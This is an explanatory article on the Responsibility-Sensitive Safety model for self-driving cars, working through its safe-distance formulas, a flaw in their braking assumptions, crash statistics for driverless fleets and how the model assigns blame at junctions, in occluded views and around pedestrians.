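# Formal safety models for autonomous machines: soundness, usefulness and verifiability

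## What a formal safety model is and the three tests it must pass

A formal safety model is a set of mathematical conditions that separates a machine's safe states and actions from its unsafe ones. People usually state safety policies in words, as when a driving instructor tells a pupil to keep a safe distance or a warehouse has a rule that robots must not run into staff. A machine cannot follow such a rule until someone expresses it in quantities the machine can measure, such as gaps, speeds and braking rates. Two competent engineers can turn "keep a safe distance" into different formulas, so someone has to judge whether either is any good.

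The best-known model for self-driving cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while working at Mobileye, the Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. They wanted the model to agree with how people interpret the policy (soundness), to let the car reach its destination without blocking everyone else (usefulness), and to make it feasible to prove that the car obeys the model (verifiability).

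### Broken parts and bad decisions

Engineers commonly divide the work of a self-driving car into three stages. Sensing builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras and other sensors. Planning, done by a component called the planner, chooses what to do, such as changing lanes or overtaking a particular car. Acting turns that choice into commands for the steering, engine and brakes.

RSS is mostly about planning, because planning is the hardest stage to test. Engineers can check a sensing system in the laboratory on recorded scenes in which they already know where every object is. Recordings are far less useful for testing a planner, because recorded drivers can't react to what the car does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare testing a planner to the human driving test, which takes place on real roads for the same reason.

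They also separate two kinds of safety. Functional safety concerns hardware failures and software bugs, and the car industry has a mature standard for it, ISO 26262. Nominal safety concerns whether a system makes safe decisions when everything works as built. A car can meet every functional safety requirement and still crash because the logic that chooses its movements is bad.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 looks like a nominal failure. A human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the robotaxi rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned underneath, whereas a human driver probably would have stopped. Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision, but here it was the wrong choice. Other failures can be harder to classify,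 because a bad rule and a software bug can produce the same behaviour on the road.

In 2017 no standard covered nominal safety. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", now covers part of it. But experts at a 2024 seminar found that the standard still offers no guidance on how safe is safe enough, according to the seminar summary by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*.

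### From never crashing to never causing a crash

No planner can guarantee that its car will never be in an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with the example of a car on a highway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. They define an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. The surrounded car has no such action, because any of its neighbours can drive into it whether it brakes, accelerates, steers or carries on. Any highway with more than two lanes will sooner or later put a car in this position, so a rule could prevent it only by keeping the car off such highways.

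Driverless cars have been involved in crashes that other vehicles set off. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online incident registry, describes a driverless car that was stopped at a red light in Scottsdale in June 2026 when a speeding SUV swerved across two lanes and hit it from behind. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that, according to police, a car in Dallas struck a man that August and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The man died.

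RSS therefore requires that the car never cause an accident, and that it be cautious enough to make up for the reasonable mistakes of others. This means deciding who is to blame, which courts have long had to do. Tort law, under which injured people claim compensation, includes a *duty of care*, which requires anyone doing something that could harm others to take reasonable care. Nobody has written down exactly what counts as reasonable. It depends on social norms, which change over time, and courts make it more definite case by case.

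A driver who had to allow for the very worst that everyone nearby might do could not drive at all. Drivers therefore rely on reasonable assumptions, such as a limit on how hard the car in front will brake. For Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a set of such assumptions amounts to an interpretation of the duty of care, and RSS is one interpretation written as mathematics. Other interpretations are possible. Theirs starts from five rules of common sense:

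1. Never run into the back of another car.
2. Never cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and do not seize it.
4. Be careful wherever you cannot see far.
5. Prevent every accident that you can prevent without causing a different one.

Most drivers would agree to all five rules, partly because words like "recklessly" and "careful" are so vague. The model has to define them precisely. The first rule, for instance, becomes a formula for the smallest permissible gap between two cars, given their speeds and some assumed limits on braking and reaction. The fifth rule requires the car to avoid an accident even when somebody else created the danger, but only if it can do so without causing another, so swerving out of a collision and into a cyclist does not count.

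### The three tests

**Soundness** means that the model's verdicts match how people interpret the policy it encodes. A plausible definition can easily fail this test. Drivers tend to think that whoever hits from behind is at fault, so a first attempt might make the rear car responsible for every collision with the car in front. If two cars are creeping up a hill and the front one slows, rolls backwards and hits the one behind, this definition makes the rear car responsible, although almost everybody would blame the front one. The same problem arises when a driver reverses at speed into a parking space, into the path of a following car.

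Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would also like a model to have a property they call utopia, meaning that no accidents happen if every road user follows the model. They count a proof of utopia as support for soundness. If everyone followed a code of careful driving perfectly and people still collided, the code would not match what people mean by careful driving.

Logicians use the word differently. A proof system has *logical soundness* if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whether or not those premises capture what people mean. Someone could build a flawless proof on the rule that the rear car is always to blame and still blame the wrong driver on the hill. The 2017 paper also uses the word a little loosely. In a remark on braking limits, it calls a model "more sound" when its assumptions about other drivers fail less often, which concerns how well the model fits traffic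 more than how well it fits human judgement.

**Usefulness** means that a machine obeying the model can still complete its task without blocking others. The paper's example of a rule that fails this test is that a careful driver's actions must not affect other road users. A car changing lanes would then have to wait for a gap large enough that nobody in the next lane had to change speed. This is careful driving, but in heavy traffic the gap may never come, and the waiting car would hold up those behind it. Overly defensive driving also confuses people nearby, who expect a car to take the openings they would take themselves.

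**Verifiability** means that one can feasibly prove that the machine obeys the model. The main obstacle is the "butterfly effect", where an action that seems innocent now leads much later to an accident that is the car's fault. The rule "do nothing that will end in a crash you are to blame for" may express the duty of care as faithfully as any rule could, but to check it, a planner would have to search through everything that all the surrounding traffic might do from now on.

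A small change to RSS would also break it. In the simplest version, the car works out its duty towards each other vehicle separately, and each duty sets a maximum acceleration. These limits never conflict, because obeying the lowest one satisfies them all. Suppose somebody adds a rule that a car should speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. This rule sets a minimum acceleration, which can be higher than the maximum set by another duty. If the car ahead brakes while the car behind closes in, the car in the middle must both slow down and speed up. To resolve the contradiction, the planner would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation, and the original proof would no longer work.

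That proof rests on an *invariant*, a condition that, once true, stays true whatever the system does next. For one car following another, the condition is roughly that the rear car can still avoid a collision by responding as the rules require. If this holds at the start, and obeying the rules at each moment preserves it, it holds for the whole drive, so no one has to check every possible future. People can make mistakes in long proofs, so some researchers use a *theorem prover*, software that checks every step. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks whether the machine still meets the model's conditions while it is operating.

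None of these tools gives an unconditional guarantee. The experts in the summary by Troubitsyna and colleagues describe formal proofs of safety as "context-dependent" and note that they usually cover a core of the system rather than all its behaviour. In 2024 they thought it unlikely that anyone could model neural networks formally, but they reported successes with decision-making and path planning, the stage RSS targets.

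### Why not simply count miles?

Proving that a car is safe takes a lot of work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the more obvious method, driving it a long way and counting the crashes, could not work.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* puts the human record at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. It assumes that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, at one per billion hours, a target drawn from air bags and aviation standards. If a car's true rate is *p* fatal accidents per hour and it drives for 1/*p* hours, the chance that it has no fatal accident is (1 − *p*)^(1/*p*). The paper proves that this chance is at least e⁻², or about 14%, and for very small *p* it is close to 37%. A test of that length with no fatal accident is therefore weak evidence that the car's true rate is below *p*. For the target rate, such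 a test would cover 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and reaching the usual 95% confidence would take about three times as many.

Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from the year before. They estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Mobileye's figure for matching humans is 30 million miles. Mobileye's higher estimate of the human death rate accounts for about a factor of three of the difference, and RAND's requirement of 95% confidence accounts for another factor of three.

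The Mobileye paper also objects that changing even one line of the planning software may introduce a new failure, so the count of test miles must restart from zero. It argues that simulated miles do not solve this problem, because a simulator may predict one planner's crash rate very well and still miss the way an odd manoeuvre by the next planner confuses human drivers.

Nine years later, at the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, still under 1% of 30 billion. Its total at the end of March was a little over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the remaining miles would take about 150 years, although the fleet is growing.

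But the 2017 calculation concerned deaths. Injuries are far more common, so the mileage is ample for measuring them. An outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official crash narratives from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police.

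| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Waymo |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |
| Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% | Teoh and colleagues |
| Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | Teoh and colleagues |

The absolute rates in the two injury rows differ by more than a factor of two because the studies cover different periods, count crashes differently and draw their human baselines from different areas. But the ratio between the driverless and human rates is nearly the same in both rows, which is decent evidence that the driverless cars do crash less often than human drivers on the surface streets where they operate.

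The IIHS study also helps distinguish causing a crash from being in one. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, and with just 13 such crashes, that difference could be due to chance. One would expect this pattern from a car that obeys the first RSS rule among drivers who sometimes break it, but neither study examined how Waymo's planner works.

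One reason to discount the injury figures somewhat is that 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison involved an empty car, which had no occupants to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the company's miles in California now carry no passenger. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Both comparisons exclude freeways. Only Waymo publishes the mileage that such a study needs, so the results cannot show whether any other company's cars are safe.

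The evidence is weakest for the most serious crashes. Waymo's 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, where the human rate would have produced about 58. That difference is large, but it depends on which drivers Waymo is compared with. A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers and found that its rate of crashes with death or serious injury was 1.5 times theirs. As the newsletter Changing Lanes points out, a single crash makes up a third of the evidence for that figure. On deaths alone, Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. A fleet that has cut injuries by four-fifths has probably cut deaths as well, but that is an inference from common crashes to rare ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distrusted the same step when other companies offered near-misses as evidence.

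Their point about new software has held up better than the 30-billion-mile figure. Waymo pools the crashes of all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for each. It uses other methods to decide whether a release is ready, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards. In December 2025 the company recalled its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the American road-safety regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked, since most of the reported incidents came after the date on which Waymo said every car had it. Waymo reported no collisions, so these incidents would not show up in crash rates.

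Miles driven before a software change can still provide some evidence of safety afterwards. The experts at the 2024 seminar discussed a middle course, in which a developer's safety argument gives a starting estimate of the risk and monitoring of the cars on the road then revises it. Under this approach, how much the earlier miles count after a change depends on how good that argument was.

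## Safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response

RSS starts with the simplest case of its first rule, in which one car follows another along a single lane and neither reverses or changes lanes. The leader may brake hard without warning, so the follower needs a gap long enough to avoid hitting it.

Many driver-assistance systems, such as typical automatic emergency braking, act on the time to collision instead of a safe distance. This is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car at 10 m/s behind one at 9.99 m/s. The gap closes at 1 cm/s, so a system that waits until two seconds remain would not act until the cars were 2 cm apart. If the car in front braked then, no system could react in time.

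### The worst case

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a gap as safe if the follower would avoid a collision even in the worst case within the model's assumed limits. In that case, the leader brakes at its maximum rate. The follower accelerates at its maximum rate throughout its response time, then brakes at its minimum permitted rate until it stops.

Six quantities describe this case. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values for the last four, taken from a study that fitted RSS to recorded driving.

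| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Follower's speed | 30 m/s |
| *u* | Leader's speed | 30 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time | 0.3 s |
| *a* | Follower's maximum acceleration during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | Follower's minimum braking afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Leader's maximum braking | 8 m/s² |

The follower's "minimum braking" is the least braking it must apply, though its brakes may be capable of much more. Hasuo describes the same quantity as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.

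While it is reacting, the follower travels *vρ* at its original speed, plus ½*aρ*² because of the acceleration. In the example that is 9 m plus 0.09 m. By then its speed is *v* + *aρ*, or 30.6 m/s. A car that brakes steadily from speed *s* at rate *b* takes *s*/*b* seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed on the way, so it covers *s*²/(2*b*). For the follower this is 30.6²/8, or 117.05 m. The leader's stopping distance is 30²/16, or 56.25 m, and it counts in the follower's favour, because the follower can use that stretch of road too. The smallest safe gap is therefore

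*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

which comes to 9 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25, or about 69.9 m. If the result is negative, as it can be when the leader is much faster, the model sets the safe distance to zero.

At 30 m/s, 69.9 m is 2.3 seconds of driving, slightly more than the two-second rule. In the worst case, the leader stops after 3.75 seconds and the follower stops after 7.95 seconds, just as its front bumper reaches the leader. If the follower had started 50 m behind, it would have hit the stationary leader at about 45 km/h. Most of the distance comes from the assumption that the follower brakes only half as hard as the leader. If both braked at 8 m/s², 11.4 m would be enough.

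Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover to show that the formula's distance *d* is no longer than necessary. If the gap is any shorter, the worst case ends in a collision.

### The hidden condition on braking

The formula compares where the two cars stop and ignores how close they come on the way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by arguing that if the cars ever reach the same speed, the leader, which brakes harder, is slower from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and checking those two moments is enough.

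This argument holds only if the follower's assumed braking *b* is no stronger than the leader's assumed braking *B*. The 2017 paper introduces this condition in the middle of the proof but omits it from the definition and the statement of the formula. Hasuo states it explicitly and calls it "crucial", and Strauss and Mitsch make it a precondition of their theorem.

The formula can fail when the follower brakes harder than the leader. Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s with *b* set to 8 m/s², the leader is travelling at 20 m/s with *B* set to 4 m/s², and the response time is zero. The formula gives a safe distance of 900/16 − 400/8, or 6.25 m. But the follower starts 10 m/s faster, and braking reduces that difference by only 4 m/s every second. The follower would need 2.5 seconds and 12.5 m of gap to match the leader's speed, so it hits the leader first.

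A follower that starts 7 m behind the leader, more than the formula requires, hits it after 0.84 seconds. The formula does not rule out this crash because it compares only the positions where the cars would stop. If the cars could pass through each other, the follower would pass the leader, the leader would pass it back, and they would stop 75 cm apart with the leader in front.

The condition depends on the braking limits that the model assumes, not on the two cars' actual brakes. With *b* at 4 and *B* at 8, the formula gives 87.5 m for these speeds, and that gap is safe even if the follower has much better brakes than the leader. A leader that brakes more gently than *B* is always further ahead than in the worst case, and a follower that brakes harder than *b* is always further back.

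The danger comes when engineers fit the limits to particular vehicles. They might raise *b* because a self-driving car brakes well, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest, and lower *B* because the vehicle ahead is a heavy lorry. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they cut the required gap from 87.5 m to 6.25 m, half of what the follower needs.

Such pairs of vehicles are common. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, analysed recordings of traffic on a US highway and estimated maximum braking from tyre friction at 7.84 m/s² for cars and 6.86 m/s² for lorries. With those figures, every car behind a lorry breaks the condition.

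### Repairing the formula

In 2016, the year before the RSS paper, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff published the exact safe distance for a follower that reacts instantly. The gap shrinks by (*v* − *u*)²/(2(*b* − *B*)) before the speeds match. They proved that this is the safe distance when the follower is faster, brakes harder and would stop sooner than the leader. In all other cases it is enough to compare stopping distances. In the counterexample the follower would stop after 3.75 seconds and the leader after 5, so this formula applies and gives 12.5 m.

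Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found the problem in RSS itself. They first confirmed the formula by comparing stopping distances, as the original proof does, but when they modelled the whole manoeuvre they found collisions halfway through the braking. Their corrected distance is the larger of the original RSS distance and the sum of the gap lost during the follower's response time and the gap lost from then until the speeds match.

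But Koopman and colleagues apply the repair whenever the follower is faster after the response time and brakes harder. They don't require that it would also stop sooner than the vehicle in front, which makes their formula too cautious in some cases. For example, a follower at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² and reacts instantly needs 56.25 m to stop behind a stationary lorry. With *B* set to 4 m/s², the repaired formula, taken literally, doubles this to 112.5 m, because under the formula the stationary lorry keeps "braking" and so rolls backwards towards the follower.

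Adding the missing condition fixes this. Write *v*′ = *v* + *aρ* and *u*′ = *u* − *Bρ* for the two speeds at the end of the response time. If *v*′ is greater than *u*′, *b* is greater than *B*, and *v*′/*b* is less than *u*′/*B*, the safe distance is

(*v* − *u*)*ρ* + ½(*a* + *B*)*ρ*² + (*v*′ − *u*′)²/(2(*b* − *B*))

and otherwise the original formula is correct. If the follower in the counterexample has a response time of 0.3 seconds and may accelerate at 2 m/s² while it reacts, it needs 20.7 m, and the original formula gives 17.6 m. In a later library of machine-checked proofs with the same title as the 2016 paper, Rizaldi and Immler (2020) cover a version with a reaction time, during which the follower holds its speed.

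*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which generates simulated near-crashes for testing self-driving software, still gets the cases wrong. For a follower that reacts instantly, it uses the larger of two distances, the difference in stopping distances and the gap that closes before the speeds match, and says that either can be larger. Rizaldi and colleagues had proved that the second is never smaller when the follower brakes harder. In that case it exceeds the first by *bB*(*v*/*b* − *u*/*B*)²/(2(*b* − *B*)), which can't be negative. *ScenePilot* therefore repeats the excess caution of the 2019 repair, but with a different effect. It uses the distance to judge whether braking could have prevented a crash, so it can wrongly label a crash as one that braking could not have prevented.

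None of these corrections changes the definition of a safe distance, because the definition covers the whole manoeuvre and not only the stopping points. *Vision Zero* extends the definition to any pair of braking profiles, which are curves that describe how the cars slow down. The gap is safe if both cars can follow their curves to a stop without colliding.

The paper uses this freedom to design a gentler system for human-driven cars, in which the braking builds up gradually. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the follower takes one second to increase its braking steadily to 4 m/s². With no response time, the safe distance rises from 56.25 m to 71.1 m. The new formula compares only stopping points, so it has the same hidden condition.

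### What the follower must do

On a single lane, the situation becomes dangerous as soon as the gap drops below the safe distance. This can happen even if the leader has done nothing wrong and no crash is imminent. During the response time, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped. The leader's only duty is not to brake harder than *B*.

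This response is usually much milder than an emergency stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at a constant 30 m/s and the follower has drifted to 69 m behind the leader, about 0.9 m too close. Slowing the follower by 1 m/s shortens the safe distance by about 8 m, so slowing it by little more than 0.1 m/s is enough.

The safe distance between two cars driving towards each other is the sum of their stopping distances, each calculated with that car's own response time and braking. When one car follows another, the leader's stopping distance reduces the safe distance instead. If two oncoming cars are both travelling at 15 m/s and use the example values, each needs 35 m to stop, so the safe distance is 70 m. This is almost the same as for one car following another when both travel at 30 m/s. Both oncoming cars must brake to a complete stop, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the one driving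 the wrong way along the lane to brake harder. The same rule covers a car that suddenly reverses towards the one behind it.

### Sideways gaps

Cars in neighbouring lanes need a safe distance too. On a bend, RSS measures positions along and across the lane, as if the road were straight. It measures the sideways position as a fraction of the lane's width, so a car that keeps to the edge of a widening lane doesn't count as moving sideways, even though it is getting further from the centre.

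A moving car never holds its sideways speed at exactly zero, because drivers and steering systems constantly make small corrections. RSS therefore ignores wobbles within a band of width *μ*, centred on the car's current sideways position. If the car returns to that position before it leaves the band, its sideways speed counts as zero. Otherwise the model uses its average sideways speed on the way out of the band. This definition depends on where the car goes next, so a car on the road can only estimate the value.

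The worst case resembles the lengthwise one, except that both cars make it worse. During the response time they accelerate towards each other at a rate *α*, and then both brake sideways at a rate *β* until neither is moving sideways. They must end up at least *μ* apart. A car already moving towards the other at speed *w* uses up

*s*(*w*) = *wρ* + ½*αρ*² + (*w* + *αρ*)²/(2*β*)

and the safe sideways distance is *μ* + *s*(*w*₁) + *s*(*w*₂), where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two cars' speeds towards each other.

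This formula also has an unstated condition, which is that both cars must still be heading towards each other when the response time ends. If one of them is moving away, the distance it covers while braking widens the gap, but the formula counts it as narrowing the gap. For example, if *ρ* is 0.3 s, *α* is 0.5 m/s², *β* is 1 m/s² and *μ* is 0.2 m, and two neighbouring cars both drift to the right at 1 m/s, the definition correctly requires a gap of 0.55 m, while the formula is again too cautious and gives 1.27 m.

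### Danger requires both gaps to be unsafe

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars driving side by side in separate lanes have no lengthwise gap, and a car directly behind another has no sideways gap, but both arrangements are normal. Under RSS, a situation is therefore dangerous only when both gaps are below their safe distances.

The basic proper response depends on whether the sideways or lengthwise gap became unsafe last, so that cars correct the movement that created the danger. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the sideways gap becomes unsafe last, and the cars must stop moving towards each other. If one car is behind another and comes too close, the lengthwise gap becomes unsafe last, and the follower must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend their argument for a single lane to prove that no two cars on a road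 with parallel lanes collide if everyone responds in this way.

Both gaps could also become unsafe at the same moment. The 2017 definition then requires both responses, while *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) requires only the lengthwise one. Exact ties would be extremely rare in continuous time, but a computer that checks the gaps at fixed intervals will sometimes find that both have become unsafe since the last check.

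### A cut-in, second by second

Suppose two cars, each 1.8 m wide, are travelling at 30 m/s in neighbouring lanes 3.5 m wide. One is 20 m ahead and starts to move into the other's lane, accelerating sideways at 0.5 m/s². The rear car stays in the middle of its lane. The limits are the same as in the earlier examples.

From the beginning, the lengthwise gap of 20 m is below the safe distance of 69.9 m. This doesn't matter while the sideways gap is safe.

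| Time | Sideways speed of the merging car | Sideways gap | Safe sideways distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m/s | 1.70 m | 0.27 m |
| 1 s | 0.50 m/s | 1.45 m | 0.62 m |
| 1.7 s | 0.84 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 2 s | 0.97 m/s | 0.70 m | 1.17 m |
| 3 s | 0 m/s | 0.23 m | 0.27 m |

After one second the merging car may still continue. At about 1.7 seconds the sideways gap becomes unsafe, and because the lengthwise gap was already unsafe, the situation is now dangerous. The sideways gap became unsafe last, so the merging car must stop its sideways movement. It has 0.3 seconds to react, and it begins to brake sideways just before two seconds. By three seconds it has stopped moving sideways, about 60 cm over the line. It may stay there or move back, but it may not come any closer until the lengthwise gap is safe. The basic response requires the rear car only to avoid drifting towards the merging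 car, not to slow down.

If the merging car breaches its duty and completes the lane change, the fifth RSS rule, on preventing avoidable accidents, applies. The rear car must assume that the merging car will carry on as it is, and look for an evasive manoeuvre that respects its own duties to other road users. Braking at 2 m/s² for three seconds would be enough, because the rear car would then be travelling at 24 m/s with a gap of 29 m, which is more than the safe distance of 26.7 m at that speed.

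If the same car makes the same move 80 m ahead, the sideways gap again becomes unsafe at about 1.7 seconds, but there is no danger because 80 m is more than the safe distance of 69.9 m. The car may complete the lane change. Suppose it begins to slow down at 2 m/s² six seconds after starting to merge. As its speed falls, the safe distance grows and the actual gap shrinks, until both are 78.6 m about 1.2 seconds later. This time the lengthwise gap became unsafe last, so the rear car must start braking within 0.3 seconds.

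A car that follows RSS has to record when each gap became unsafe, because the positions of two cars too close together in one lane are not enough to determine which of them has to respond.

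## Soundness: does the model agree with human judgement?

Soon after RSS came out, Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the model's inventors, challenged its critics to find an accident for which RSS assigns blame contrary to common sense. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, reported that Mobileye had looked for one and found none.

Under the definition behind these verdicts, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to follow its proper response, so one or both parties can be responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed many of the rules by trying a simple definition of fault, finding an accident for which it gave the wrong answer, and fixing the definition.

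### Cars that move backwards

The rule that the rear car is always at fault failed in two earlier cases, when a car rolled backwards down a hill into the one behind and when a driver reversed fast into a parking space. In each case RSS treats the two cars as oncoming traffic, so both must brake when the gap becomes unsafe. Suppose the rear car is stationary on the hill and the front car rolls back at 1 m/s. With the earlier example values, the safe distance is about 85 cm. When the gap falls below that, the rear car already meets the braking requirement because it is stopped, so the front car alone is responsible if it keeps rolling.

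In the parking case, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs a gap of 17.1 m to a stationary car, and 19.7 m to one that is reversing towards it at 3 m/s. If the approaching driver brakes as required but the other keeps reversing, the reversing driver is responsible. If the reversing driver stops in time and the approaching car still hits, the approaching driver is responsible. If neither brakes, both drivers are responsible. Most people would probably agree with all three verdicts.

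### Priority at junctions

The rules for parallel lanes give absurd results at a junction. A car approaching on a side road is moving sideways fast relative to the main road, so the rules would require drivers on the main road to slow down for it even if it was about to halt at a stop sign. RSS therefore assigns each car to a route and gives some routes priority over others.

In RSS, a green light gives a route priority, but a car with priority must still stop for one that is already in the way, if it has room. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that the driver with the red light is to blame for any crash, because it would blame a driver who is stuck in the junction when the light turns green for the crossing traffic. Nobody thinks a green light entitles a driver to ram the stuck car.

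Two cars on crossing routes are at a safe lengthwise distance if any of three conditions holds. When the distance becomes unsafe, what the cars must do depends on which condition held just before.

| Why the gap was safe | Duty when it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|
| The car without priority could still stop before entering the other route | That car must brake, and the car with priority may drive normally |
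| One car was in front, and the other could stop behind it | The car behind must brake, even if it has priority |
| The cars could not reach the same spot at the same time | Both must brake |

"In front" usually means closer to the area where the routes cross. A car approaching a green light at 15 m/s needs 35 m to stop, so it must start to respond when it is 35 m from the stuck car. If it drives on and hits the stuck car, it is responsible. But if another driver runs the red light only 10 m in front of it, it cannot stop in time, and that driver is responsible.

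The middle row of the table can lead to a doubtful verdict. Suppose a car pulls out of a side road 40 m ahead of one travelling at 15 m/s on the main road. The main-road driver has room to stop but fails to brake and hits the other car. RSS holds only the main-road driver responsible. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* concedes that people would often partly blame the driver who pulled out.

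Mobileye answers that the model errs in only one direction, because it never assigns the company's own car no blame when people would blame it. This is true if the self-driving car is on the main road. If the self-driving car is the one pulling out, RSS assigns it no blame although many people would, so the guarantee fails in the situation it was meant to defend. Mobileye even counts a self-driving car's ability to merge assertively from a side road as an advantage.

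### Traffic that the driver cannot see

Drivers often defend themselves after a crash by saying they couldn't see the other person. Always accepting this defence would excuse carelessness, but a car that assumed the worst about every hidden place could hardly move. If a building blocks the view along a main road, a hidden car could always be travelling too fast to stop, however far away it is.

RSS deals with this by defining an *exposure time*, the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight between two road users, whether or not the driver was looking. From then on, the ordinary rules apply. Before then, a car must allow for anything that might be hidden, except in two kinds of "unreasonable situation".

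One kind involves unreasonable speed. Suppose a driver coming out beside the building can see 40 m up the main road, and the assumed speed limit for hidden cars there is 15 m/s. A car just out of sight at that speed needs 35 m to stop, so the driver may pull out. A car travelling at 25 m/s would need about 90 m. If it hits the merging car, the speeding driver is responsible, because RSS also forbids road users to exceed the limit where others can't see them. The speed compared with the limit is the average between the start of the danger and the exposure time, and the limit is higher on a route with priority.

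The same approach covers sideways movement. A car might emerge from behind a parked bus and enter a lane far enough ahead of the next car to satisfy the ordinary rule for changing lanes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that people wouldn't call this safe, because the emerging driver didn't make sure that others could see the car. RSS therefore limits how fast hidden road users may move sideways, and drivers passing the bus can rely on that limit.

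The other kind of unreasonable situation could arise only if somebody had already broken the rules. For example, three cars are in a line on a highway, and the front one is stationary. The middle car swerves at the last moment, leaving the stationary car in the path of the rear one. To guard against this, the rear driver would always have to leave room to stop for a stationary car hidden by the car ahead. At 30 m/s, that takes 126 m with the earlier values, compared with 70 m for following a moving car.

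RSS lets the rear driver assume that the middle car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If it is, the middle car can always stop before the obstacle, and the rear car can always stop behind it. If the assumption is false, the rear driver must brake or swerve as soon as the stationary car comes into view. If that is not enough, the rear car crashes and nobody is clearly responsible. The rear driver made a permitted assumption, the stationary car did nothing, and the middle driver, who swerved, broke a duty but did not hit anyone.

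Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also prove that no collisions happen if all road users follow the rules, even when some can't see each other, so the gap can appear only after somebody has broken a rule. In this example the driver who swerved broke one, and many people would blame that driver. Courts can too, since a driver can be at fault without touching another car. Shashua describes a possible addition called "blame transitivity", under which whoever starts a chain of events is responsible for all of it. This would make the driver who swerved responsible, but Mobileye left it out of RSS.

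### Pedestrians

The rules for pedestrians are similar but use different numbers. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, but cars have priority on a road with a pavement, where a driver may assume that people will not suddenly run into the road. At a crossing with lights, priority changes with the signal. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light, the car must stop if it still has room to, and is not responsible if it doesn't have room.

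A standing pedestrian could set off in any direction, so RSS accounts for every straight line from where they stand. Suppose the pedestrian has a response time of 0.5 s and can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s². In the worst case, they speed up for half a second, covering 25 cm and reaching 1 m/s, and then need another 25 cm to stop. The car must therefore always be able to stop outside a circle of radius 50 cm around the pedestrian. A car heading straight for the pedestrian at 30 km/h needs 12.6 m to stop, so it has to respond from about 13 m away.

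The rule is less convincing for a car that is driving past. Many people would call it dangerous to pass a pedestrian at 50 km/h with 60 cm to spare, even though the car never enters the circle. RSS adds some clearance because the car might steer during its response time, but the pedestrian's share of the clearance remains 50 cm at any speed.

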